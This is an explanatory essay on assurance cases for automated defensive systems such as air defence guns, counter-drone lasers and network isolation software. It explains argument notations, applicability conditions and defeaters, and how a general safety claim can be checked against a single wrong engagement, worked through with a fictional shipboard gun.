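# Assurance cases for automated defensive systems and whether they can be checked against one decision

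## Automated defensive systems and assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated use. Engineers usually call it a safety case when the property is safety. Regulators and armed forces use assurance cases to decide whether a hazardous system may enter service. Some of these systems defend automatically, responding to an attack with little or no time for a person to step in. Examples include air and missile defences, ships' close-in guns, counter-drone lasers and software that cuts a compromised computer off from its network.

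Suppose an authority approves an automated defensive system as safe, and the system later destroys an aircraft that posed no threat. An investigator then asks whether the approval covered that action. The approval rests on an assurance case, an argument about the system across all its expected uses, but the investigator is asking about one shot, fired with the software, settings and crew in place that day. The argument may not be enough to answer that question.

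An American case from 2026 shows that a safety assessment can leave open whether a particular decision was right. In late February, the US military used a laser to bring down a "seemingly threatening" drone near Fort Hancock, Texas. The drone belonged to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), Funk and Toropin (2026) reported in *‘Our heads are exploding’*. About six weeks later, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, announced the result of a safety assessment it had carried out with the Pentagon. It concluded that such lasers "do not pose undue risk to passenger aircraft" (FAA, 2026). That may well be true, but the finding came after the shot and concerns only airliners that might cross the beam. It does not address whether the crew had picked the right drone.

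### The systems and the time they have

At least 89 militaries operate air defence systems, according to *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study published with the campaign group Drone Wars UK. Close-in weapons such as Phalanx, a radar-directed gun, protect a ship or base out to about 15 kilometres. Area defences such as the US Army's Patriot fire missiles over longer distances. Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard combat system, can also engage ballistic missiles. Counter-drone weapons are newer and more varied. Some jam radio links, while others use microwaves, lasers, bullets or small drones that ram the intruder. They are also moving into domestic airspace. The US military says its border laser has destroyed 11 aircraft since becoming operational, according to *Army Says Border Laser Cut Drone Activity 75%* (Ryan, 2026), though that figure does not measure how many threats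 were stopped. *Pentagon selects four directed-energy systems for counter-drone pilot* (Singsit, 2026) reported that by October the Pentagon had chosen four laser and microwave systems for a homeland-defence pilot.

In automated cyber defence, a program watches for signs of intrusion and then blocks traffic, disables an account or isolates a machine. These actions don't involve explosives, but isolating a hospital's server can still hurt people who had nothing to do with the attack.

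These systems all have to respond in very little time. After Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with low-flying missiles in 1967, some navies wanted guns that could react faster than a gunner. Bode and Watts give a response time of around six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it for several close-in systems, including the Dutch-built Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1. The figure is approximate, because they draw on manufacturers' material and press reports and call their entries indicative. In six seconds, a missile travels about two kilometres at the speed of sound and about ten at five times that speed. Malicious code poses a similar problem when it copies itself between machines faster than an analyst can read the alerts.

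### Modes, identification and rules

In an air defence engagement, radar detects an object and a computer works out its speed and trajectory. The computer then compares the track with approved engagement zones, which the operators build from data on civil flight paths and friendly aircraft. If there are several threats, the system ranks them. It then either fires or waits for a person to decide.

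That last step depends on the mode. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator approves the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too brief for a person to take part in directly, so automatic mode is close to a necessity there, while against ordinary aircraft it is a choice. The distinction between the modes is also less firm in practice. Bode and Watts point out that when only seconds are available, an operator's approval can shrink to a brief chance to object.

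Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. A correct answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly. Silence is much weaker evidence that it is not, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder or outdated codes is also silent. Somebody must therefore decide how to treat a silent aircraft. That decision depends partly on the rules of engagement, which are the orders and directives that authorise or limit the use of force. Commanders change these rules as a conflict develops and often keep them secret. Two batteries with identical software may treat the same silent aircraft differently because their orders differ.

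The surroundings matter just as much. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in crowded airspace, where misidentification is far more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, the guidance was not to use automatic mode. Inspecting the code alone would not have revealed that logic reasonable for Safeguard's job was unsuitable for Patriot's.

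### What an assurance case contains

This is why the standard definition of a safety case requires it to show only that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) and Rushby's *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015) both quote this definition. Engineers call the range of uses and surroundings in which the safety claim holds the operating envelope.

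An assurance case has three main parts. The claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "this battery is acceptably safe to operate near civil air routes". The evidence includes test results, analyses and service history. The argument explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim. Older safety standards mostly listed the evidence a manufacturer had to produce and left the reasoning unstated. Rushby, a computer scientist, regards the explicit argument as the main novelty of assurance cases.

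Context and assumptions limit the claim to particular circumstances. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, uses the example of an insulin pump, where the top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use". The context defines each term. The pump is the device in the design document, as shipped to wholesalers. Routine use means following the user's guide to treat listed conditions. Adequately safe means that the makers have reduced the risk from every hazard as far as is reasonably practicable. If a hospital modifies the pump, the claim no longer covers it, however good the evidence was. An assumption is a statement on which the argument relies. A case for an air defence battery might assume that every friendly aircraft in the area carries a working transponder with current codes. That assumption could become false from one day to the next without any change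 to the battery.

Much of this vocabulary goes back to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s proposed a model for arguments that support a conclusion without proving it. Hawkins lists the model's six elements. Officials announced the findings on the border laser in outline, not as a formal case, but the findings fit these elements fairly well. The test details come from C4ISRNET's *us military eyes high energy laser dome for domestic air defense* (2026), and the warrant and rebuttal below are inferences from them.

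| Element | Its role | In the border laser finding |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The conclusion | The laser poses no undue risk to passenger aircraft |
| Data | The facts offered in support | Up to 8 seconds of fire at a grounded Boeing 767 fuselage, from maximum effective range, caused no structural damage |
| Warrant | Why the data support the claim | An airliner in flight would be no closer, would spend no longer in the beam and would respond in the same way |
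| Backing | Support for the warrant | The beam's energy dissipates with distance |
| Qualifier | The strength of the claim | "Undue" risk, not zero risk |
| Rebuttal | Circumstances in which the claim fails | The aircraft is closer, the beam dwells longer, or it strikes something other than the fuselage |

An Army officer said that the team had fired from various distances, but the table gives only the result at maximum effective range, where the beam is weakest. Writing out the rebuttal makes it easy to see that the results from closer range, which a reviewer would want, are missing.

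Experts disagree about the value of Toulmin's model. Hawkins holds that existing notations, which build on it, already provide everything a good safety case needs. Rushby calls the model's influence on the field unfortunate. Toulmin was concerned with disputes in areas such as ethics and aesthetics, where the parties may not agree on their premises, and Rushby thinks his model gives up the great advantage of logic, the ability to check reasoning separately from the subject matter. Both views have merit for an investigator explaining a single event. The rebuttal in Toulmin's model provides a place to record exceptions. Rushby's separation narrows the inquiry, because if the reasoning is valid, the investigator only has to find out whether each premise was true at the time.

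Neither approach makes an assurance case a guarantee. Nobody can test every path through a large program or foresee every situation, so Rushby treats assurance as strong support rather than proof. Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, takes the same position in *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021). It also advises developers to try to make the system misbehave, and says that if they find no negative evidence at all, they probably have not looked hard enough.

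### From reactors to weapons

Safety cases began with industrial plants. After the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor, the British nuclear industry started writing narrative justifications of its designs, and legislation made them compulsory in 1965. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens recommended that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulators should set goals instead of prescribing methods. Two years later an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough killed 28 people, and the new Health and Safety Executive drafted rules that would have required something like a safety case from hazardous sites. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167, Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases for the offshore industry. According to Rushby, reportable offshore accidents in Britain then fell by more than 75 per cent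 within a decade, but the fall alone does not show how much was due to safety cases and how much to other changes the industry made after the disaster.

In the late 1970s, British engineers were considering an American reactor design that relied on computers for functions including emergency shutdown. They found no good way to fit a computer into a narrative safety case, so they began to require an explicit argument connecting the evidence to the safety goals.

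Defence also adopted the method, with mixed results. In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft, XV230, over Afghanistan. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review, called the aircraft's safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool" and concluded that a competent one would have prevented the loss. A reviewer can sometimes connect a general case to a single event, and Haddon-Cave could do so because this case had missed key dangers in the aircraft itself. A wrong engagement, in which a defensive system fires at something that is not a legitimate threat, may involve no such defect. Unlike a chemical plant that releases its contents, which has plainly failed, a missile battery that destroys an aircraft has done what its designers built it to do, and whether that counts as an accident depends on who was in the aircraft.

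### Two ways to fail

A defensive system can fail to stop a threat, or it can harm something that was not a threat. Reducing one error often increases the other. Suppose a system scores how threatening each tracked object looks and fires at those above a threshold. Over some period, 10 missiles and 1,000 harmless aircraft cross its area. If a low threshold makes it fire at 99 per cent of the missiles and 1 per cent of the aircraft, it will on average miss 0.1 missiles and fire at ten aircraft. If a higher threshold lowers those rates to 90 per cent and 0.1 per cent, it will on average miss one missile and fire at one aircraft. These numbers are invented, but in general moving the threshold reduces one error and increases the other. Better information, such as a clearer radar picture or a few more seconds of observation, can reduce both.

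Commanders make the same trade-off when they restrict who may fire. After Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, the US Air Force stopped the units from engaging anything without specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get authorisation, and in Hawley's account the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. By luck, no more missiles came, so the restriction appeared to do no harm.

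An assurance case has to address both firing on friendly forces and failing to fire on a threat, because a battery could avoid the first error by never firing. Dstl describes a similar balance in approving a system, where too little assurance may lead an organisation to field it while it is still unsafe, or so late that the benefit is lost.

Even excellent safety checks can address the wrong error. A director at AV, the laser's manufacturer, described a series of automated checks that run whenever the operator presses the fire button. His examples were whether the beam points away from protected zones, the subsystems are working within safe limits, the laser has locked onto a target, the interlock switches are engaged and the software checks are satisfied. A single failed check blocks the shot. None of the five examples concerns who owns the target, so a shot at a CBP drone could pass them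 all.

### Three questions about one action

After a harmful action, people tend to ask whether the system was safe, and the word covers at least three different questions.

- Is the system acceptably safe in general, within its operating envelope?
- Did the crew use it, on this occasion, in the way the case assumed?
- Was this particular action right?

An assurance case normally accepts some small rate of failure, so a crew can meet every condition in a sound case and still shoot down a friendly aircraft. That is a residual failure, and it does not by itself refute the case. A crew can also ignore half the conditions and hit a real missile, which does not show that the conditions were unnecessary.

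In the Fort Hancock shooting, the FAA's finding is relevant only to general safety, and only to the part that concerns passenger aircraft. It cannot establish proper use in February, because the assessment did not yet exist and the crew had no conditions from it to follow. Even after the assessment, C4ISRNET noted, the agreement between the agencies did not appear to settle who has the final say over a shot when their jurisdictions overlap. As for the action, the drone's ownership shows that the target was no threat, but whether the crew judged badly depends on what their screens showed and what anyone had told them about CBP flights that day.

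Each question also needs its own records. The assurance case and its evidence bear on general safety, and they exist before the event. To check proper use, an investigator needs the system's configuration at the time (the exact software version, settings, loaded codes and equipment state), the orders in force and the crew's training. To judge the action, an investigator needs a decision record and usually later information about what the target really was. A decision record is the stored data used to reconstruct what the system and its crew knew and did. An investigator with only the assurance case can determine what should have been true when the crew fired, but not whether it was true.

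## How the argument in an assurance case is built

An investigator needs an argument with separate, explicit steps to work out what should have been true when a crew fired. Engineers usually draw this argument as a diagram. The example of a fictional gun makes the diagram's conventions easier to follow.

Suppose a warship carries a gun for shooting down drones. Its software, version 4.2, considers a radar track only if the track is within 5 kilometres, gives no IFF reply and lies outside a corridor for friendly flights. The software then classifies the track as hostile or non-hostile from its speed, size and path, and in automatic mode the gun fires at hostile tracks. The makers have tested it up to sea state 5, when waves reach about 4 metres. They claim that it misclassifies at most 1 in 1,000 of the non-hostile tracks that meet all three conditions. Their evidence is 3,000 independent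 trials without a misclassification, which supports the claim with about 95 per cent confidence.

### Goal Structuring Notation

Researchers at the University of York devised Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s, influenced partly by Toulmin. The current rules are in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), written by volunteers from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network. GSN has six main elements.

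| Element | Symbol | Role | Example for the gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The gun met the error rate in trials |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How lower goals support a higher one | Argue from the trials to the gun on the ship |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | The trial log |
| Context | Rounded box | Information that defines or limits a claim | What counts as a non-hostile track |
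| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement the authors leave unsupported | Friendly pilots keep to the corridor |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for a choice | Why 1 in 1,000 is tolerable |

Arrows with solid heads link a goal to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads link it to its context, assumptions and justifications. The diagram may not contain loops, so no goal can end up supporting itself. Each goal is a claim, so guidance in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* requires it to be a full statement, not a label such as "software testing".

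When two goals support a third, the authors assert that the truth of both is enough to establish the third. If one of the lower goals is false, the higher goal loses its support but may still be true. For example, a gun with the wrong software version might classify tracks at least as well as version 4.2, but nobody has shown that it does.

Context and assumptions apply to the entire branch below the point where they attach, so authors do not have to repeat them. Anyone checking a claim low in the diagram therefore also has to read the levels above it, in case an assumption there no longer holds. A justification applies only to the element it is attached to.

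In GSN, authors can mark a claim with a hollow diamond to show that they have not yet developed its support. They can also place a black square on a link or a piece of evidence to point to a separate argument about how far to trust it. SCSC states that using GSN does not establish that an argument is true.

### Claims-Argument-Evidence

The other notation, Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE), has only the three elements in its name. Adelard, a British safety consultancy, uses an extended form in a report for Dstl by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021). This form allows only five types of reasoning step, which Adelard calls blocks. Researchers derived them by studying real safety cases.

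Concretion makes a vague claim precise, such as by replacing "the gun is acceptably safe for friendly aircraft" with a rate of 1 in 1,000. Decomposition divides a claim into parts, such as performance at short range and at long range. Substitution transfers a claim from one object to an equivalent one, such as from the gun on the test range to the gun on the ship. Evidence incorporation connects a claim to the document that directly supports it. Calculation or proof derives a value, such as an error rate from a number of trials.

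Each block has a side claim, which explains why the step is legitimate. For the substitution above, the side claim is that the two guns are equivalent in every respect that affects classification. GSN can record the same reasoning in a justification or a confidence argument, but CAE makes it harder to overlook. Even so, Bloomfield and colleagues note that authors often omit side claims from outlines to save space, though a real case needs them in full. For someone investigating a single shot, side claims are the worst part to leave out, because a claim like the equivalence of the two guns can be true when the ship sails and false a month later.

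### The gun's case, from top claim to evidence

Either notation could express the gun's case. In words, the tree looks like this:

- Top claim: in automatic mode and within its operating envelope, the gun wrongly classifies as hostile at most 1 in 1,000 non-hostile tracks.
  - Context: a non-hostile track is any object that poses no threat to the ship, however it looks on radar.
  - Assumption: friendly pilots who carry no working transponder keep to the corridor.
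  - Strategy: show that the gun met the rate in trials, that the gun on the ship matches it, and that the crew uses it only where the trials apply.
  - Claim 1: version 4.2 met the rate in trials.
    - Claim 1.1: it classified none of 3,000 non-hostile tracks as hostile. Evidence: the trial log, with each object's true identity from a separate source.
    - Claim 1.2: the trials were independent of one another. Evidence: the trial plan and an analysis of shared causes of error.
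    - Claim 1.3: the trial tracks resembled the traffic the ship will meet. Evidence: a comparison with radar recordings from earlier patrols.
  - Claim 2: the gun on the ship performs like the gun in the trials.
    - Claim 2.1: it runs version 4.2 with the same settings. Evidence: the installation record.
    - Claim 2.2: its radar and IFF equipment work as well as they did in the trials. Evidence: acceptance tests and the maintenance schedule.
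  - Claim 3: the gun engages only in circumstances that the trials covered.
    - Claim 3.1: the software rejects any track that is beyond 5 kilometres, replies to IFF or lies in the corridor. Evidence: tests of each rule.
    - Claim 3.2: the crew keeps the codes and the corridor up to date and leaves automatic mode above sea state 5. Evidence: the operating procedure and training records.

This is only one branch of the full case a navy would need, which would also cover missed threats, stray rounds and faults that make the gun fire without a hostile classification.

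Claims 1.1 and 1.2 concern how the trials went, which a crew at sea can't change, so their truth is fixed from the day of approval. The truth of the other claims can change from one day to the next. The applicability conditions restate those other claims as conditions that must hold at the moment of a decision. The first five below concern configuration, the next five the operating envelope, and the last the crew and its procedures.

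| No. | Applicability condition | What follows if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The gun runs version 4.2 with the trial settings | The trial results describe a different classifier |
| 2 | Radar and IFF equipment work as well as in the trials | Tracks are less accurate, or friendly replies go unheard |
| 3 | The gun holds the current IFF codes | Friendly aircraft seem silent |
| 4 | The gun holds the current corridor, and friendly aircraft without working IFF are using it | Silent friendly aircraft reach the classifier |
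| 5 | The gun is in automatic mode | An operator's approval, which the trials did not test, becomes part of the decision |
| 6 | The track is within 5 kilometres | No trial covers classification at that range |
| 7 | The track has given no IFF reply | The gun has broken its own rule |
| 8 | The track lies outside the corridor | The gun has broken its own rule |
| 9 | The sea state is 5 or lower | The ship may roll more than it did in any trial |
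| 10 | Traffic resembles the traffic in the trials | The error rate may be higher than 1 in 1,000 |
| 11 | The crew has the required training and follows the procedure | Conditions 3, 4 and 9 lose their main safeguard |

Some conditions depend on others. Suppose the trials used mostly hobby drones, survey drones and birds, because friendly helicopters normally answer IFF and never reach the classifier. If the ship's IFF codes are a day old, those helicopters start to reach it. The software has not changed, but the figure of 1 in 1,000 no longer applies to the traffic it is sorting. The failure of condition 3 has caused condition 10 to fail.

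Condition 10 is also the hardest to check. A reviewer with the right records can answer yes or no to most of the others, but "resembles" has no agreed threshold. Whoever writes the condition could set one, for example by naming the types of object and the speeds in the trials. If the approval leaves the word undefined, a dispute is more likely after an accident.

### The Adelard templates

Assurance cases are rarely written from scratch. Bloomfield and colleagues provide argument templates for systems that include machine learning, each with notes on suitable evidence and likely objections. They designed the templates with an unarmed transport vehicle and a surveillance drone in mind, and they exclude systems with "any autonomous war fighting capability". They also assume little tension between safety and operational need, whereas a gun involves a lot of it because holding fire can kill the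 ship's own crew. The templates still help show what the gun's argument tree assumes, but Adelard does not endorse that use.

The overall argument is that the safety requirements capture everything that matters, that the system meets them at deployment, and that it will continue to meet them. The requirements therefore have to be well-defined, complete and valid. For example, a limit of 1 wrong classification in 1,000 is well-defined, but it might be invalid if the ship meets so many harmless drones that even that rate would be intolerable.

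In the hazard analysis template, the inputs are criteria for tolerable risk, a suitable method and qualified people. The outputs are the dangerous scenarios, their credible causes and the possible controls. For the gun, one scenario is firing at a friendly helicopter, one cause is an expired set of codes, and one control is a lock that disables automatic mode when the codes expire. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that controls can introduce new failures, and this one could disarm the ship during an attack. They accept that nobody can prove a list of hazards complete. Where hazards vary with the deployment, they suggest strictly defining the intended surroundings and having the operators review that definition before each mission.

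The safety monitor template is for components too complex to verify. A simpler runtime monitor watches such a component and triggers a recovery action when the component nears the edge of a safe region. The monitor may contain several types of guard. On the gun, an environment guard could measure the ship's roll and end automatic mode in heavy seas. A health guard could alter the radar data slightly and check whether the classification changes. A behaviour guard could block any shot into the corridor.

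A stable mistake could pass all of these guards. If the software learned from data that contained no seaplanes, it might call every seaplane hostile, even when the input changed slightly. "Hostile" is also a normal output, so a guard that looks for abnormal outputs would not catch the mistake. More sensors help only if they fail independently. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five independent sensors each detect 90 per cent of objects, a majority vote detects about 99.1 per cent. Five sensors that learned from the same incomplete data would tend to miss the same objects.

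In the template, confidence in a learned sensor rests on how the developers built it and how it performs in trials. Evidence on development covers the algorithm, the tools, the data and the training process. Trials range from pure simulation to the real world. Simulation can stage a near-collision cheaply and repeat it exactly, though the images may be unrealistic. Trials at sea provide real data, but the testers have little control and can seldom repeat an encounter. The difficult step is combining the evidence from development and trials, and Bloomfield and colleagues concede that the field lacks validated models for inferring a sensor's reliability. A score on a standard set of images does not show how often the sensor will fail per track.

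The template for change over time matters as soon as the makers release version 4.3. The 3,000 trials tested version 4.2, and they count as evidence for the new version only if someone can show that the change leaves classification unaffected. This is especially hard to show for a learned component, because retraining can alter its behaviour in cases that nobody meant to change. Bloomfield and colleagues call for regression tests, which check that the new version performs at least as well as the old one, and for an updated assurance case with fresh approval. They add that a phased release may leave several versions in service at once. Two ships in the same task group could then have the same gun running different versions, with different assurance. Bloomfield and colleagues also list the need to support accident investigation among the objections to a plan for managing change, and they answer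 it with adequate logging.

### SACE and AMLAS

York's method starts from the system's surroundings. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, version 1.1 (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), divides the safety argument into two parts at the top level. The first is the argument that the system is safe inside its defined operating context, and the second is the argument that it remains safe outside it.

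SACE has eight stages. Developers define the operating context, identify hazardous scenarios, and specify how the system must behave to stay safe. They then derive safety requirements, justify the design, deal with failures the design might introduce, plan for operation outside the defined context, and verify the result. They often have to return to earlier stages during later ones.

The description of the surroundings needs the right amount of detail. For a shuttle bus, Hawkins and colleagues advise listing children separately from adults because the difference affects safety, but they also warn that too much detail makes the analysis unmanageable. "Non-hostile aircraft" would be too coarse a category for the gun, since a gull, a hobby drone and a helicopter look different on radar and hitting them would have very different consequences.

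To find hazardous scenarios, developers take each decision and compare the real state of the world with what the system believes. Applied to the gun, the method gives this table:

| The track is | The software believes it is | The gun | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-hostile | Hostile | Fires | Wrong engagement |
| Non-hostile | Non-hostile | Fires | Wrong engagement despite a correct classification |
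| Non-hostile | Either | Holds fire | Safe |
| Hostile | Non-hostile | Holds fire | The threat may reach the ship |
| Hostile | Hostile | Holds fire | The threat may reach the ship despite a correct classification |
| Hostile | Hostile | Fires | Intended engagement |
| Hostile | Non-hostile | Fires | Intended result, by accident |

The second row shows a gap in the gun's top claim. The claim limits the rate of wrong classifications, so a fault between the classifier and the trigger could cause a wrong engagement that doesn't count towards that rate. In SACE, a hazardous scenario consists of the situation, the state of the surroundings and the decision. It doesn't include the system's belief, which Hawkins and colleagues treat as a possible cause. An investigator can likewise establish first what the gun fired at and then why.

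A system needs a way to recognise when it has left its operating context and a strategy for minimising risk when it has. A delivery robot can usually stop. For a gun in sea state 6 with drones approaching, stopping may be the more dangerous option, so its designers might require a switch to semi-automatic mode instead. Whether that is safer depends on how well an operator can judge tracks in those seas, which needs its own evidence.

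Hawkins and colleagues limit SACE to work before deployment on a single system, and the method takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given. It doesn't cover individual components. For components that learn from data, York has a companion method called AMLAS, the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), AMLAS is mainly concerned with justifying the training and test data, along with the safety requirements and measures for the model. If the gun's classifier were a neural network, SACE would produce the requirement of 1 in 1,000 and AMLAS would guide the argument that the network meets it, but neither would record whether the crew had loaded the codes that morning.

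### When the weapon makes the judgement

The Royal Navy assures equipment (conditions 1 and 2) separately from people (condition 11). Equipment authorities show in a safety case that a weapon is "safe to operate" and obtain a certificate. Training authorities and commanding officers make sure that people "operate safely". Senior people called duty holders are responsible for the remaining risk, and the greater the risk to life, the more senior the duty holder who must accept it. The UK Ministry of Defence (2025) defines the accountable person as the individual who answers for "Operate Safely"; that person's title varies between regulations.

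*Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, by Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, compares the separate assurance of equipment and operator to a car's roadworthiness certificate and its driver's licence. Their later article, *Operating itself safely* (2025), uses the example of a handgun. Certificates cover the gun's design, calibration and maintenance, while the soldier's training covers when to pull the trigger. If software inside the weapon decides when to fire, the equipment makes the judgement that training used to assure. Training authorities cannot examine a model's training data, and equipment authorities cannot assess its judgement with the usual software standards.

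They propose an additional category for the overlap, "safe to operate itself safely". It would supplement the existing certificates, because the weapon would still have ordinary hardware and its maintainers would still need training. Assurers would examine everything from individual computations to the training data, the surroundings and the effects on nearby communities. A new system would receive interim accreditation for a particular environment. Full accreditation would follow extensive use with consistently safe results, and the authorities could withdraw it at any time.

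The proposal would apply only to autonomous systems, which Spayne and colleagues define as those whose decisions nobody can reduce to a table of inputs and outputs. Most of the 20 people they interviewed from the ministry and industry confused these with automated systems. If the fictional gun follows fixed rules, the existing division between the two authorities can handle it, though not perfectly. For example, the codes in condition 3 are part of the gun's state, but a sailor has to load them, so the condition doesn't clearly belong to either authority.

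The route to full accreditation is also partly circular. The navy needs a record of safe use before it can fully trust the weapon, but it has to deploy the weapon to obtain that record. Interim approval limits the exposure but doesn't remove the circularity. The researchers say that full assurance is unattainable, that some systems will never qualify, and that buying autonomous systems as the rule is not currently viable. Their assurance model was still being validated through interviews when they described it. Official policy was also unsettled. Parallel Parliament's *Navy* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the minister Luke Pollard said the maritime safety regulator was preparing several options for more flexible rules on autonomy, for consideration by April 2026.

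### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

The ministry created the duty holder structure after Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of Nimrod XV230, an aircraft whose safety case had failed. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved in the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for some 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed.

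The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that building an assurance case encourages confirmation bias, because someone whose task is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to explain away evidence that it isn't. Authors often write a claim before they have the evidence for it, and SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) warns that such claims can become self-fulfilling prophecies unless someone also looks for counter-evidence.

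Suppose the gun's testers ran 3,002 trials, and in two of them the gun classified a flock of gulls as hostile. The team finds that the radar was slightly out of alignment on both days and declares the two trials invalid. That may be a sound decision, but only the failures gave the team a reason to look for a fault, so the same misalignment might have gone unnoticed on other days. The final tree shows 3,000 trials and no failures. If the team had counted even one failure, the lowest error rate they could claim at the same confidence would have been above 1 in 1,000.

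Critics also question whether safety cases work. Habli and colleagues, who support the use of safety cases, report that there is little robust evidence that they are effective and that industries have adopted them largely because they seem sensible. The Nimrod disaster is evidence that a bad safety case can do harm, but one disaster cannot show how often authors make the same mistake.

### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

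One reply is to include defeaters in the argument, which are specific reasons why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument might be wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe that a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim without showing that it is false. A report that version 4.2, on another ship, had classified hundreds of harmless drones as hostile would rebut the gun's top claim. Discovering that the testers flew the same 30 drones along the same route 100 times would undercut the claim, because the 3,000 repetitions would not be 3,000 independent trials, though the gun might still achieve the rate.

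GSN now marks a challenge with a dashed arrow and a defeated element or link with a cross. A challenge can also be challenged. The SCSC standard requires critics to challenge the right part of the argument. In the example of the 30 drones, the log is accurate, so crossing it out would be wrong. The fault is in the step from the log to the claim about independent trials.

In eliminative argumentation, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed, authors build confidence in a claim mainly by identifying reasons to doubt it and eliminating them. A case with good answers to 15 of 20 known doubts is therefore weaker than one with good answers to all 20. Bloomfield and Rushby include such doubts, called defeaters, in Assurance 2.0, which they proposed in 2020. They want authors to search for doubts so thoroughly that no credible new information would overturn the conclusion. The Adelard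 templates apply some of the same ideas, including restricted reasoning steps and explicit side claims.

Authors can respond to a defeater in several ways. For the 30 drones, they could run new trials with more varied aircraft and routes. They could also narrow the claim to the types of drone they tested, which would tighten condition 10 and leave the crew with a smaller envelope. Or they could keep the defeater on the diagram as a doubt they have reduced but not removed, and someone would then have to decide whether the remaining doubt is acceptable. If the authors keep answered defeaters on file, a later investigator can see what doubts they had and why they were satisfied.

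Including defeaters improves on a case that contains only support, and would probably have exposed the two discarded gull trials. But someone has to look for the defeaters, and a team that believes in its gun may list only the doubts it knows how to answer. Bloomfield and colleagues held workshops with outside experts to find more, and they say a systematic process for identifying defeaters needs continuing research. They also see a possible regress. If the review panel lacks the right expertise, its list of doubts is doubtful, and so is any review of that panel.

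There is also no agreed way to calculate how much confidence remains. Bloomfield and colleagues call this "very much a research topic". People often just judge that the answered doubts no longer matter. Two competent reviewers could reach different verdicts on the same defeaters. Experiments give some idea of how well reviewers perform.

Defeaters are also answered for the system in general. A critic of the gun might object that its codes could be out of date. The authors reply with a procedure that requires the crew to load new codes every morning, together with training records and an alarm. That may be enough to justify approval, and they can reasonably mark the defeater as closed. But on a particular morning, the sailor may have loaded yesterday's codes and someone may have silenced the alarm. The assurance case would still list the defeater as closed while the gun was treating every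 friendly helicopter as silent.

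## What a general safety claim says about one decision

The case for the fictional gun supports a statement about a rate. For any non-hostile track, let W mean that the gun wrongly engages it. The claim then has this form:

P(W | K, C) ≤ p

K is the configuration the case describes, C is the set of other conditions, and p is the highest acceptable probability of a wrong engagement. For the gun, K covers applicability conditions 1 to 5, C covers conditions 6 to 11, and p is 1 in 1,000. The vertical bar means "given", so the formula sets no limit when K or C fails. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the gun fires at every track it classifies as hostile and at nothing else.

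This p is a rate per non-hostile track, not per hour or per shot. If a ship meets ten times as many non-hostile tracks, its gun will on average make ten times as many wrong engagements and still satisfy the claim.

To apply the claim to one shot, an investigator has to establish that the gun matched K, that C held when it fired, and that the evidence was still valid. Evidence can become invalid without any change on the ship, for instance if someone learns a year after approval that the testers reused the same 30 drones.

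Even if all of that checks out, the shot may still be a residual failure, because the claim concerns a rate. It implies only that a non-hostile track, picked at random from those the claim covers, had at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being fired on. A gun with exactly that chance of firing on each non-hostile track has a 63 per cent chance of at least one wrong engagement in its first 1,000 such tracks. A commander who produces the approved case has therefore shown that wrong engagements should be rare, but not that this engagement was correct.

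### Four possible findings

After a harmful shot, an investigator who compares the event with the claim can reach four findings.

| Finding | What the investigator has to show | Example with the gun |
|---|---|---|
| The configuration differed | K did not match | The gun held yesterday's IFF codes |
| The conditions differed | C did not hold | The crew left the gun in automatic mode in sea state 6 |
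| The claim never had adequate support | The evidence or argument was already flawed at approval | The testers reused the same 30 drones |
| Residual failure | K and C held, the support was adequate, and the gun still erred | The gun classified a hobby drone as hostile, within the accepted rate |

Several of these can be true of the same shot. Old IFF codes are a difference in configuration, but they also add friendly helicopters to the traffic the classifier has to sort. If the testers had also reused their drones, loading the right codes would restore K and C, but the claim would still lack support.

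A shot counts as a residual failure only after the investigator has ruled out everything else for that shot. An incident with several shots can include both a residual failure and other findings, for instance if a sailor corrects the codes halfway through. Because this finding is reached by elimination, poor records make it too easy to reach. If nobody stored which codes the gun held, finding no discrepancy does not show that the configuration matched, and the investigator should leave the question open.

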